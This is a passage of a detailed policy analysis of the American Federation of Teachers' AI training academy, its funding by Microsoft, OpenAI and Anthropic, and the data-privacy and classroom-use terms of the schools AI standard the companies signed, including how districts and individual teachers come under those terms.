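Microsoft is providing about 54 percent of the Academy's $23 million, OpenAI 43 percent and Anthropic 2 percent, based on the amounts in Digital Journal's *Major US teachers union teams up with AI giants*. The Microsoft and OpenAI money covers five years, while Anthropic's appears to have been for 2025 alone. If the Academy reaches its target of 400,000 educators, the funding comes to $57.50 per educator, which would pay for a short course at most.

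Critics say the AFT could have paid for the Academy on its own. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* cites the union's filings with the Labor Department, which show $220 million in dues and $60 million in investments for the year to mid-2024. The companies' contributions average $4.6 million a year, about 2 percent of those dues. The AFT could have covered that amount, but its surplus that year was only $3 million, so it would have had to cut other spending, draw on its investments or raise dues.

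### The dispute over the conflict of interest

The Academy holds the contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, so it has to act if either company breaks its promises. If it found a serious breach by Microsoft in mid-2027, Microsoft would still owe it about $7.5 million, assuming equal installments. The Academy's staff would have to weigh enforcement against their own budget. Outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft was free to stop paying, because the funding contracts were not public when the critical history appeared. The Academy has less Anthropic money to lose, though it may hope for more.

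The strongest opposition within the AFT came from California. On 17 September 2025, representatives of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. The AFT's California affiliate, CFT, followed on 4 October. In its resolution, CFT (2025) called the money a "massive conflict of interest" that undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI out of their classrooms. CFT also barred its own officers and staff from taking part in company-funded AFT programs without its executive council's approval, and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial arrangements.

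The dispute reached the national convention in July 2026. Resolution 50, printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026), said that the union had grown too close to AI companies, which was "corrupting the image and credibility of our union" and making strict regulation harder to demand. The committee recommended a different AI resolution, Resolution 49, and treated Resolution 50 as precluded. Delegates adopted Resolution 49, which appears in AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026). They therefore approved the leadership's general approach to AI without voting separately on the criticism.

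Outside the unions, the education writers Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney (2026), in *An Uncomfortable Union*, call the partnership "a strategic error" because they believe the companies want to replace teachers. They point out that the AFT stopped taking money from the Gates Foundation in 2014 after members objected to the foundation's influence on education policy. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, was milder, telling Gecker that the industry could help schools teach AI skills quickly but that these companies "have a stake".

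In a letter the AFT sent to members on the day the Academy opened, Weingarten called worries about technology companies' role legitimate and said that educators had helped design the curriculum. The AFT's executive council endorsed the Academy two weeks later. In *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the AFT accepted funding from technology companies but promised that educators would remain central to the Academy's governance. The unions own the training materials. In May 2026 Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum.

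No independent review has confirmed that last claim, and a company can influence training without writing the curriculum. In Gecker's article, the caption for a photograph of the San Antonio workshop calls it "a Microsoft AI skilling event". Roy Bahat, the AFT member who proposed the Academy and was due to join its board, runs a venture capital fund that invests in AI startups.

The AFT's conduct is good evidence that the companies did not buy its silence. While taking their money, the union campaigned for a tax on them and for limits on their products, and it got two of them to sign binding terms. This is much weaker evidence about enforcement, where the Academy has more to lose and has not yet faced a public test.

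### Whether US labor law restricts the payments

The main federal restriction on company payments to unions probably does not cover AI companies' payments to the AFT. Section 302 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 makes it a crime for an employer to give money to a union that represents its employees, seeks to represent them, or would admit them as members. Congress wanted to stop employers from bribing the unions they bargain with, and the AFT does not bargain for the staff of Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the AFT already accepts nurses and public employees as well as teachers. If its membership rules were broad enough to admit an AI company's staff, Section 302 might apply to that company's payments.

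A similar gift from Microsoft to the Communications Workers of America, which represents some of the company's video game workers, would be illegal unless it fit one of Section 302's exceptions. The section also forbids employers to pay union officers in order to influence their decisions, even when the union does not represent the employer's workers. A 1959 law requires unions with private-sector members to publish annual accounts, and requires employers to report many payments to unions. These reporting rules reveal some payments, but they do not stop an organization from being less critical of its funder.

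### What another union would have to decide

The AFT's experience leaves open whether a union must take a company's money to get an agreement. Both companies that signed fund the Academy, but OpenAI pledged twenty times as much as Anthropic and has not announced a signature. Refusing the money is safer for a union that can pay for its own training. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, took a smaller risk by accepting a $325,000 Microsoft grant for online courses. A union that accepts funding should put the training program and the right to enforce the contract in separate organizations, ask for the money in advance, and publish the funding agreement.

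Opening talks with several companies gives a union alternatives if one stalls. The AFT talked to three and announced each agreement when it was ready, so Microsoft's signature put pressure on the other two. But exemptions negotiated by the first company to sign can carry over into the other companies' contracts. A union can limit this by showing the draft to a second company before settling with the first, and by refusing any exemption it would not want the first company's competitors to have.

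It also helps if the union writes the first draft. A company's standard terms usually begin with what the company needs to do with data, so the union has to argue for each restriction. The AFT began with its members' principles and made the companies argue for exceptions. A smaller union may lack the lawyers to do this, but it can start from the Standard, which is public, and focus on the exemptions that Microsoft and Anthropic obtained.

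## Writing the terms on data, teaching decisions and product changes

The firmest terms in the Standard restrict what the company does with data. The terms on teaching are looser, and the list of prohibited uses, which some commentators have described as bans, does not bind the company. Anthropic's wording is confirmed only through the definitions and the opening of the training ban, where it matches Microsoft's. The later clauses discussed below come from the version the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Microsoft.

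### Covered data and telemetry

Student data means any information directly related to an identifiable student. It includes names, grades, prompts, AI outputs tied to a student, device identifiers and metadata. If it is unclear whether information qualifies, the company must treat it as student data.

Covered data also includes whatever teachers, administrators or schools generate while using the product. If a teacher uploads a lesson plan and asks Claude to shorten it, the plan, the request and the shorter version are all covered, even if none of them mentions a student. The unions' three-point summary refers only to student data, but Modan reported that the limits on use also apply to educators' information.

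The definition excludes telemetry, meaning de-identified technical data about how the product runs that nobody can reasonably link to a student or educator. The company may link telemetry to a particular district to debug, plan capacity or "make product improvements", among other purposes. It may not use telemetry to train generative models, advertise, profile users or infer their behavior.

Because the restriction names generative models, a company could claim the right to train other kinds of model on telemetry. A model that predicts when the company's servers will be overloaded would be harmless. One that predicts which features keep teachers logged in would be less so, though the ban on behavioral inference might rule it out.

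De-identification can also fail. Sparks describes studies in which AI models identified people in anonymized data by cross-referencing background facts and writing style. None used student data, and essay text should not count as technical data. The greater risk is that a company classifies file names, search terms or other data close to content as telemetry. A union could prevent this by listing the permitted telemetry fields, such as response time, error code and product version.

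### The training ban and its safety exception

The training ban also forbids the company to benchmark AI models with covered data. This makes the ban broader than its title suggests, because training changes a model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its outputs, while benchmarking only measures how well a model performs. Microsoft could not, for example, test a new model by running teachers' old prompts through it. The ban on training still applies if names are removed from the data or if the data is used to create artificial examples.

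The exception lets the company process covered data to detect, prevent or investigate harm to users and threats to security. These include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, bullying and hacking. The company must use the minimum data necessary, keep it only as long as reasonably necessary, and use it for no other purpose. If anyone challenges the processing, the company has to show that it met these conditions.

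It is hard to tell where the safety system ends and the main model begins. A classifier is usually a separate program that sorts text into categories such as dangerous and harmless, and a company can improve it without changing the model that writes lesson plans. But the exception also allows improvements to a "safeguard, or functionality", and it lets the company build safety functions into a broader model. A safeguard can be the main model's own trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and improving that tendency means changing the weights of the model that every other customer uses.

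The exception probably does not cover this. The parties agreed to interpret it narrowly, and if the Academy asks, the company must confirm each year that no improvement derived from covered data has passed from safety systems into any other model. A union writing its own text could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to standalone classifiers.

Anthropic's K-12 terms contain a simpler sentence: the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". It has no safety exception, so on its face it is stronger than the Standard. But Anthropic can change those terms on 30 days' notice, while both parties must sign any amendment to the Microsoft agreement. Signing therefore mainly prevents Anthropic from withdrawing its July promise on its own for data it already holds.

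### Collection, ownership and deletion

The company may collect only what is strictly necessary to deliver the product. The Microsoft agreement prohibits keystroke logging, behavioral tracking, continuous attention monitoring, long-term profiling of students or educators, and biometric collection such as voice prints and gaze tracking. But this list is headed "no exceptions without explicit written approval from the EDU Customer", and the EDU Customer is normally the school or district. A teacher's employer can therefore waive the teacher's protection against keystroke logging without asking the teacher or the union. Another union could require its own consent for any monitoring of staff.

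Before activating a new feature likely to increase risks to students, the company must assess how the feature would affect privacy. It follows its "standard practices" for the assessment and shares the documents only on request, subject to confidentiality.

All covered data "belongs exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students". The company may not sell it or use it for advertising, research or product development. It may share the data only to provide the service, comply with the law or keep minors safe. The district can export the data at any time in common formats such as CSV or PDF, and the company must store it in North America or the European Union.

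The ownership clause is meant to keep the company from claiming the data, but it omits the teachers who wrote much of it. This may change little in New York, because the federal appeals court for the region held in *Shaul v. Cherry Valley-Springfield* (2004) that a district owned the tests, quizzes and homework problems a teacher had prepared. The Academy and Microsoft also cannot transfer a teacher's copyright by signing a contract with each other. Still, the AFT's own ten-point plan calls for protecting educators' intellectual property, and this clause names the employer as owner. The district also holds the export right, so a teacher who changes jobs has no right under the Standard to take her lesson plans with her.

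After the district starts a deletion, the company has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. It must clear backups on a cycle of no more than 180 days. The text is unclear on whether the two periods run together or one after the other, so a backup could survive for almost a year. Legal holds and safety investigations can extend either period. But in its guide to the product's data terms, Anthropic promises to delete a departing district's data within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. The Standard does not reduce stronger protections in a district's own contract, so the shorter period should apply.

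The bans on training and selling are permanent, but it is less clear how long the duty to report data breaches lasts. Under Principle 9, it lasts as long as the company holds the data. Under Principle 10, it ends after two years or when the company no longer holds the data, "whichever occurs first". If a company kept data for three years and had a breach in the third, it would have to report the breach under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10. Sparks described the duty as permanent, which is presumably what the unions wanted, so they should fix the wording at the first renewal.

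### Memory controls

Memory files are what a product saves about a user between sessions, such as preferences or summaries of past conversations. If a product keeps student data about a person, that person must be able to see it in plain language, permanently erase it and use the service with memory off. The company may use a memory file only to serve that user.

These rights fit a product with student accounts better than one for teachers. A student whose reading problems appear in a teacher's memory file has no account to view it with and would have to ask the school. The district's control over memory also applies only "upon request".

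One sentence in the Standard requires the district to switch off any memory that its own retention rules do not cover, and the company must provide a way to do so. But under Principle 5, nothing in the Standard imposes an obligation on a district, so nobody has an enforceable duty to switch the memory off.

### Human review, companion features and AI agents

No covered AI system may make decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". The company meets this duty if its product lets someone review the decision, even if no one does. According to the unions' summary, as relayed by NJTODAY.NEWS, educators "remain responsible" for consequential decisions. This protects teachers' authority but also makes them answerable for the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's K-12 terms likewise require the customer to judge when human review is appropriate.

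The company must publish a plain-language account of how its products generate outputs, what data it used to train the models and how the products tend to fail. It may not intentionally build a system that generates content the company knows to be materially false. Ordinary errors do not breach this rule if the company keeps reasonable safeguards and corrects significant problems. For self-harm, violence and similar subjects, the company must "evaluate risk mitigations", including crisis protocols, but the contract sets no performance standard.

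The rule on companions forbids features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", to simulate friendship or to keep students engaged longer than a task requires. Whether a feature breaks this rule depends on the company's intentions. If students became attached to an ordinary homework helper, the company could reply that it had designed the product for homework. A rule about the chatbot's behavior would be easier to apply. It might forbid a chatbot from telling students it has feelings for them, or from sending messages urging them to come back.

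Agentic features act for a user, for example by sending a message, submitting work or buying something. The district must be able to turn them off for students. Features that act outside the company's own systems on a student's behalf must be off until an administrator enables them. Any agentic feature also needs the customer's explicit approval, limited permissions, human oversight and a complete log.

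Teachers get no equivalent default. Education Week reported in July that Claude for Teachers includes two agentic tools, Claude Code and Cowork, which teachers could use to analyze class data. A teacher with an individual account is the customer, so she would be approving the tools for herself. It is also unclear whether general tools like these count as covered products.

### The list of prohibited uses

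Principle 4 also contains a list that looks like the strongest labor protection in the document. It covers automated grading without human review, automated discipline, automated placement, emotional assessment and surveillance to predict behavior. It mentions both students and educators, and the heading ends with "no exceptions".

The same heading begins: "the Academy will instruct that educators cannot use AI for the following prohibited uses". This commits the Academy to teaching the prohibitions. It does not require Microsoft to block these uses or districts to avoid them, and a teacher who ignores the lesson has not breached the contract. Other clauses impose duties on Microsoft that partly overlap with the list.

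| Use on the list | The company's closest duty | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Grading without human review | The product must allow for review or prior approval | A teacher accepts every suggested grade unread |
| Discipline based on AI analysis of behavior | The same, plus no behavioral tracking unless the district approves it in writing | A principal pastes in incident reports and asks what penalty to impose |
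| Placement in courses, ability groups or special education | The product must allow for review or prior approval | A school adopts the AI's suggested groups after a glance |
| Emotional or psychological assessment | No emotional inference from biometric data unless the district approves it in writing | A teacher asks for a judgment of a student's mood based on an essay |
| Surveillance to predict behavior | No behavioral tracking or long-term profiling unless the district approves it in writing | The district approves it, or buys monitoring software elsewhere |

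Commentators have missed this difference. *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문* (Oh Min-gyu, 2026), a South Korean labor researcher's analysis of the Anthropic deal, lists all five uses as banned by the agreement. Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* is closer to the text but still overstates the company's duty. It reports that the standards stop Microsoft's products "from making decisions in schools without human oversight", but the products only have to allow for oversight.

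This arrangement has a practical reason, since Microsoft cannot easily tell why a teacher wants an essay summarized and does not run schools. But the list addresses the wrong people where teachers' own interests are concerned. Administrators decide whether to discipline or monitor a teacher, and a training course for teachers does little to restrain administrators.

A company could have accepted some of these limits as rules for its product. A hypothetical clause might read: "The product shall not release an AI-generated grade until the teacher has opened the student's work and confirmed the grade." The teacher could still skim the work, but the union could check whether the company had built this step into the product.

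Addendum A of the Microsoft agreement, a form that the Academy and the company fill in together, has more force. Its printed box of prohibited uses includes disciplinary decisions and grading without review. But the form applies only to the Academy's own use of the product, so it doesn't protect a teacher in Cleveland, for example.

### Security, equity and information for families

The security terms are detailed and fairly conventional. The company must encrypt covered data, require multi-factor authentication for staff who can access it, and limit each employee's access to what the job requires. It must cut off a departing employee's access within 24 hours, fix critical or high-severity weaknesses found in testing within 30 days, and fix medium ones within 90 days. It must notify the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, but it does not have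 to tell the affected teachers directly. Anthropic already advertises the same encryption standards for Claude for Teachers, so it probably gave up little by agreeing to this principle.

On equity, the company must support screen readers, captions, dictation and translation, and test its tools on diverse groups of students. It may deploy a tool that works materially worse for students of color, students with disabilities or English learners, but not "without disclosing known limitations and presenting a remediation plan". Every student under the same subscription must get the same features.

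The most demanding equity term requires the company to pay, within 12 months, for independent, peer-reviewed research on how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, and the company may not edit or delay their findings. Because the clause gives the researchers no access to covered data, they must rely mainly on public or licensed data, synthetic data and properly authorized studies. This protects privacy, but they may learn less about how a product performs in real classrooms.

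Principle 7, "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", gives families information but no new right to consent. Within 90 days, the company must produce a plain-language guide and answers to common questions, after hearing the Academy's comments. Families can put questions directly to the company only if it is a data controller, meaning it decides how and why to use the data. Anthropic describes itself as a processor that acts on the customer's instructions, and it forwards parents' requests to the teacher or district, which could mean more work for a teacher with an individual account.

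### Notice of new features

The operative terms of Principle 9 only require the company to give notice of significant new features and let the district's administrators manage the settings, although the principle opens with the statement that "Educators, not vendors, decide" how AI products evolve in classrooms. Neither parents nor classroom teachers get controls of their own, despite the claim in the headline of the AFT's September release that the agreement "Hands Parents and Educators Control".

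Principle 9 also sets no notice period, so a company could announce a feature on Friday and activate it on Monday. The company may give notice by posting on a website. The Academy's checklist at the end of the document refers to "required 30-day notices", although no principle requires them. This looks like a remnant of an earlier draft with a firmer rule.

A company's policy changes can matter as much as new features. A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, two days after the unions announced their agreement. The K-12 terms incorporate this policy, which includes requirements for high-risk uses, AI agents and products serving minors. Because Anthropic sets those rules itself, a union that wants a say in them should ask for notice of policy changes as well as product changes, with a fixed period for comment.

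### Twenty-eight essays

Suppose a teacher uploads 28 essays with the students' names on them to Claude for Teachers, asks for feedback on each, and leaves memory on. Suppose also that Anthropic's copy has the same clauses as Microsoft's and that the district's contract includes them.

She first needs authorization from her school or district, as Anthropic made clear in August. Under the K-12 terms, the customer promises to have that authority and agrees to defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the material submitted. On an individual account, the teacher is the customer, so if she uploads the essays without permission and a parent sues Anthropic, the terms could require her to pay for the company's defense. An addendum for public schools softens this requirement where state law forbids such promises, but it does not apply to individual accounts, so she is better off using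 the district's account.

Almost everything in the exchange falls within the definition of covered data. The essays and Claude's feedback on them are student data because they relate to an identifiable student. The teacher's instructions and grading guide are covered because an educator generated them. If memory saves a note that one boy struggles with topic sentences, that note is covered too.

The district's retention setting determines how long Anthropic may keep the conversation. For its own accounts, the Academy intends to delete prompts and outputs at the end of each session, but a district can choose a longer period. Suppose the teacher deletes the conversation on 1 December 2026 and the district's rules allow immediate deletion. The 180-day limit for active systems would end on 30 May 2027. If the backup period began only then, copies could remain until 26 November 2027, when her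 students would be in another grade. The memory may also hold a summary of the deleted conversation, so she would need to check it separately.

If one of 28 essays describes a plan for suicide, Anthropic may process that passage to detect the danger and may use it to evaluate or improve a self-harm classifier. The minimum-necessary rule should keep the other 27 essays out of this work, except for any scanning needed to find that passage. Anthropic may not use any of the 28 to make Claude better at commenting on essays.

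Telemetry might record that someone in the district uploaded 28 files, that one upload failed and that the response took 40 seconds. Anthropic could use this data to fix the upload tool or plan server capacity, but not to work out that a particular teacher leaves her marking until Sunday night.

When a district runs the account, its primary owner can turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats, files and projects. The Standard does not restrict this, so the district could read the essays and feedback in a teacher's chats, along with any frank remark she typed about her principal.

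### What the terms do for teachers as workers

Teachers gain some protection against the company. It may not train on their lesson plans, sell their data, use it for advertising or build profiles of them from telemetry. It may not log their keystrokes or track their behavior unless the district approves. The Standard also treats AI as a support for teachers' judgment, and the Academy will teach against using AI to assess teachers' emotions or discipline them.

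The Standard has no terms on jobs, staffing, workload or pay. If AI cuts the time a teacher spends giving feedback on 28 essays from five hours to one, no clause stops the district from assigning her another class or entitles her to more money. The Standard also doesn't give her the right to refuse to use AI, or paid time to learn it or check its output.

The agreement also leaves employers free to use AI to evaluate staff. A principal could paste notes from a classroom visit into a covered product and ask for a rating. The company would have to allow for human review, but the reviewer would be the same principal. The notes would be covered data, so the company could not train on them, but that status would not give the teacher a right to see or contest the rating.

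Usage figures raise a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, administrators can "see adoption across schools". If those figures identified individual teachers, a principal might treat low use as resistance to change, or heavy use as laziness.

An AI company controls what each user can see in its product. The unions could have asked it to tell teachers when an administrator opens their chats, to keep individual usage out of reports, and to let departing teachers export their materials. Granting these requests would have made the product somewhat less appealing to districts, which are the company's customers, and that may be why the Microsoft agreement contains none of them.

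### Whether this is a privacy contract or a labor contract

The text supports calling it a privacy contract. Its stated rationale is that "children come first", and the footer on every page reads "When in doubt, protect the student". Common Dreams reported that one union leader called the Microsoft deal a "hard-fought, ironclad privacy agreement". School districts routinely sign data privacy agreements with software companies, and many cover the same subjects. The strongest evidence is that the rights to own, export and delete teachers' data belong to the teachers' employer, whereas a labor contract would normally give workers rights against the employer.

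On the other side of the argument, software that drafts lessons, records how teachers use it and proposes grades affects how much discretion teachers have and how closely managers can watch them. American labor law has long treated such matters as working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board held in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that a private employer had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. In *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court required Ford to bargain over food prices in its plant even though an outside caterer ran the cafeteria, so something a supplier provides can be a condition of employment. State law governs public schools, but the same reasoning applies.

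Oh accepts that the Anthropic agreement is not a collective agreement in law, but finds that its clauses read like one. He argues that the unions accepted the technology on condition that they set the terms of its use, and that only people who knew classrooms could have written rules against scoring students' attention by their gaze or typing. He is right that the unions bargained over conditions of use, but the agreement is a privacy contract with some useful protection for workers. Its conditions mainly restrain the supplier and leave the employer's power over the same tools almost untouched. In *Ford*, the duty to bargain fell on Ford, the employer, and not on the caterer.

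### How the Anthropic and Microsoft texts differ

The confirmed differences are minor. One definition spells "subprocessors" as one word in the Anthropic copy and as two in Microsoft's. The Anthropic copy was signed with Docusign and Microsoft's with Adobe's service. The Anthropic copy is 29 pages long and Microsoft's is 31.

The Anthropic copy starts its first principle slightly later than Microsoft's, on page 4 rather than at the bottom of page 3, so layout does not explain its shorter length. The text after that point must be more than two pages shorter. The difference is most likely in the addenda, where Microsoft's copy has a long description of how the company processes data in products such as Azure and Microsoft 365, and a table of notes on its certifications. A shortened or missing principle could also explain the gap, but Oh's account of the Anthropic agreement makes that less likely.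 He describes the limits on keystroke logging, the export formats, the settings for children under 13, the ban on companion chatbots and the controls on new features, all of which appear in Microsoft's text.

Each company records its exceptions in Addendum C, and Microsoft lists two. The first is that it lacks one of the required certifications, for AI management, which it aims to obtain by the end of 2027. The second exempts Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practice public speaking, from Principle 2's entire list of prohibited practices. Microsoft promises to process only the data needed for coaching during an activity the user starts, and not to use it for monitoring or profiling. Some exemption makes sense because software has to analyze speech to coach a speaker. But this one also lifts the bans on gaze tracking and precise location tracking, and a narrower exemption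 would have named only the practices the two products need.

Anthropic's entries in Addendum C are unconfirmed. Claude for Teachers has no obvious need for a public-speaking exemption, but an exemption for memory or for the agentic tools, Claude Code and Cowork, is worth checking for because it would affect teachers more than anything on Microsoft's list.

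## Bringing schools and individual teachers under the terms

A district can hold Anthropic to the Standard only if the protections become part of the district's own contract with the company. The AFT says this happens automatically for districts that already use Claude for Teachers. The wording of the contract suggests that it does not, and in late November 2026 Anthropic's published terms for schools still did not mention the Standard. The Standard does not appear to cover teachers who signed up on their own, although Anthropic's ordinary terms give them some of the same protections.

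### Whether a district has to ask

Anthropic's signed copy of the Standard requires the company to make the protections available to districts "upon request" within 90 days of the effective date. The ten principles apply to the education products it provides to a customer "who has opted in to the principles". A district can ask at any time, and Anthropic must give it a simple way to do so. The company can then add the protections to the district's existing agreement without copying the Standard word for word.

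News reports described a more generous arrangement. Modan reported that the terms would apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts. In *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準*, a Taiwanese news report that cites the magazine Campus Security Today, 何 (2026) went further and wrote that they would apply automatically.

The Microsoft announcement had caused the same confusion. Sparks reported that Microsoft's terms would apply to existing contracts from 1 November. But Microsoft promises in its fact sheet only that districts "can add them to new or existing agreements" without renegotiating or renewing, and the trade publication K-12 Dive described the arrangement the same way. The AFT may have been loosely describing the same arrangement when it said "automatically".

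Anthropic's published documents do not support the stronger claim. A public district that signs up for Claude for Teachers accepts the K-12 terms of service, an addendum for public bodies and a data processing agreement. On 20 November, ten days after the announcement, none of the three mentioned the Standard, the Academy or the AFT. The main body of the K-12 terms had not changed by 29 November. The terms also contain an integration clause, which makes these documents the "entire understanding" between Anthropic and the customer and would be an obstacle for a district that tried to rely on the AFT's press release.

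Anthropic can normally change its K-12 terms on 30 days' notice, but for public districts the *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) requires both sides to agree in writing before any change to the customer's rights takes effect during a current order. This rule protects districts from worse terms, but read literally, it would also stop Anthropic from adding the Standard to a district's current order without the district's consent. Districts are unlikely to object to extra protection, and Anthropic would look foolish if it disowned a promise it had publicized, but a school lawyer would want more assurance than that.

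The evidence suggests that districts have to ask for the terms. Anthropic's 90 days end in January or February 2027, and it may still send customers a notice that settles the matter, though there was no public sign of one by early December. Until it does, a district should ask for an amendment signed by both sides, which could be as short as this: "The protections of the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools, Version 1.0, form part of this agreement and prevail over any less protective term."

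The contract needs to say that the Standard prevails because Anthropic's data processing agreement overrides the other terms wherever they conflict. If the district added the Standard only to the main terms, a weaker rule in the data processing agreement could override it.

### What a district gains by opting in

Anthropic's terms already forbid training on customers' content, selling personal data and using it for targeted advertising. They are stricter than the Standard on one point, requiring Anthropic to report a security breach within 48 hours instead of 72. But the Standard's 72 hours can start earlier, because it covers reasonably suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones.

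Opting in adds the ban on benchmarking models with covered data and makes clear that the data can't be used for training even after names are removed. If Anthropic's copy matches Microsoft's, opting in also limits storage to North America or the European Union, requires notice of significant new features and keeps the training ban in force after the contract ends. These improvements matter less than they would with a company whose ordinary terms allowed training.

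### Free accounts for individual teachers

Anthropic first offered Claude for Teachers directly to teachers. In July, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* told administrators there was "nothing a district needs to provision". A teacher proves her employment with a school email address and a document such as a contract or pay stub, then accepts the K-12 terms herself. She becomes Anthropic's customer, and her district may not know the account exists.

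The Standard does not protect a teacher whose district has no agreement with Anthropic. By definition, a covered product needs "authenticated usage under an agreement between the educational entity and the AI Provider", and only an educational entity, which an individual teacher is not, can be the customer that opts in.

The definition fairly plainly excludes a teacher with an individual account, unless her school authorized her to accept the terms on its behalf, which would make the school the customer. One argument for including her is that Weingarten said in July that Anthropic was "committing to these principles in their new Claude for Teachers", which at the time existed only as individual accounts. The contract also has a guiding principle that favors educators in cases of doubt, but it helps only when the wording is unclear.

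A teacher with an individual account has the protections in Anthropic's K-12 terms and data agreement, including the ban on training. But she has no guarantee against changes to them, because the addendum that protects public districts from mid-order changes does not apply to individual accounts.

Anthropic could fix this by writing the Standard into the K-12 terms. Individual teachers accept the same terms, so the change would reach them after 30 days without any action by their districts. A union negotiating its own agreement could demand this change and set a deadline: "By 1 March, the company shall include these protections in its standard terms for schools and for individual educators."

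### The August clarification about student records

When Anthropic launched the product, it suggested that teachers upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records so that Claude could help them plan lessons, Langreo reported. Critics objected within days. Amelia Vance, the student-privacy specialist, said a software company cannot declare itself compliant with FERPA, because the law binds schools. The district has to decide which of the law's exceptions allows the company to see the records, or whether parents must consent. She said teachers can very rarely make that decision themselves.

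Anthropic revised its launch post twice. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August it switched the examples to de-identified data. This second revision coincided with the launch of the district offering, which let districts authorize the use of student records.

Anthropic now tells teachers with individual accounts, on its help page, not to enter identifiable student information unless they have authorization. The K-12 terms require every customer to promise that they have authority, but if Vance is right, few teachers with individual accounts can truthfully do so.

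Removing names may not be enough, because FERPA's rules treat information as identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community could use it to identify the student. Sparks gives the example of an essay about a family fight during a vacation in Maine. A colleague who knew the family might recognize the writer even without a name. Anonymous answers to a multiple-choice quiz carry much less risk, and a teacher without authorization should keep to similar material.

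If a principal authorizes a teacher to upload named essays to her individual account, the district's permission solves the FERPA problem, but the contract is still between the teacher and Anthropic, and the Standard does not cover it.

### Products and users outside the Standard

The definitions exclude general-purpose products, so the Standard does not cover the consumer version of Claude. Before August, Anthropic was directing districts that wanted central management to its discounted pricing for nonprofits, and the Standard probably does not cover any plan a district bought in that period either.

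The district version of Claude for Teachers is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*, it combines the teaching features with the company's full business product, including Claude Code, Cowork and a design tool. The lesson-planning tools plainly fit the definition, but Claude Code is a programming tool, and the definition excludes "development" products. Anthropic could reasonably treat the whole package as one educational product, but a district that opts in should get that classification in writing.

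The Standard also does not cover other companies' apps built on Claude. It binds Anthropic's subprocessors, the firms that handle data on Anthropic's behalf, but an app maker that buys access to Claude is Anthropic's customer. Sparks's summary of the Microsoft agreement lists data held by "third-party vendors like Khanmigo or PowerSchool" among the data that must be encrypted, but the agreement's text supports this only when the vendor processes the data for Microsoft.

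Claude for Teachers also connects to some outside apps, including MagicSchool, Canva and TeachFX, which gives teachers feedback based on recordings of their classes. In its K-12 terms, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for features that other companies supply. But Microsoft's copy of the Standard extends the training ban to Microsoft's "third-party partners", and Anthropic calls the companies behind these apps its partners. If Anthropic's copy has the same phrase, the Academy could argue that Anthropic must stop them from training on what teachers send through the connection. That argument is reasonable but untested, so a district would do better to read each app's own privacy terms. In district accounts, administrators have to switch on each connection before teachers can use it.

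Because students cannot have Claude for Teachers accounts, the Standard's rules on companion features and student settings barely apply to this product. A student over 18 who uses Claude does so under Anthropic's consumer terms. Younger students are more likely to encounter Claude inside another company's classroom app, which Anthropic's agreement with the Academy does not cover.

### The district's checklist

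Microsoft's copy of the Standard ends with a list of 25 steps to complete before using a product with real data. The National Academy for AI Instruction wrote the list for its own privacy officer. No clause requires a district to follow it, but it describes the work involved well.

| Main steps | What a district would do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the agreement and record approved uses | Ask for the Standard and settle which document prevails | A lawyer who knows school data contracts |
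| Check certifications, data flows, subprocessors and security tests | Read the audit reports and judge whether any gaps matter | A security specialist |
| Set retention, deletion and memory | Choose settings that satisfy state rules on public records | Legal advice and an administrator |
| Set limits by age and restrict actions taken for students | Very little for Claude for Teachers, much more for student products | An administrator who knows the product |
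| Review evidence on accessibility and fairness | Judge how well the product serves disabled students and English learners | Special education staff and some statistics |
| Train teachers and inform families | Run sessions, send notices and answer questions | Mainly staff time |
| Test data export and name contacts for a breach | Export a sample and decide who takes an urgent call | Ordinary IT staff |

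Many small districts will be unable to complete the legal and security steps. Nearly half of American school districts have fewer than 1,000 students, and in some of them one person runs the network, repairs the laptops and orders the software. That person can test an export, but few people in that job could read a penetration-testing report and judge whether an unresolved weakness is serious. The Academy's officer has to repeat the checklist before turning on any significant new feature, and ten more tasks recur every year, including a new privacy review and retraining for teachers.

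Anthropic's set-up process is also designed for districts with technical staff. The person applying must have authority to accept the terms for the whole district and be able to change its internet domain records and connect its sign-on system.

Large districts can write their own rules. Prince George's County Public Schools (PGCPS) in Maryland has an AI addendum for suppliers that lets the district turn off AI features and end a contract if a supplier adds AI to an existing product while changing its terms unilaterally. Suppliers must also report new versions that contain AI within 60 days of release. The district may therefore learn of a feature after it has arrived, but the Standard sets no deadline for reporting.

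Small districts would do better to share the work, since most of the evidence about encryption or subprocessors is the same from state to state. Many states have regional agencies that buy services for several districts, and Anthropic's public-sector addendum lists such agencies among its possible customers. One agency could review the security documents and draft the amendment for all its members, leaving each district to choose its settings and train its staff. The AFT could also help by publishing a model request letter and its own completed checklist for each product.

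### A district with an Anthropic agreement

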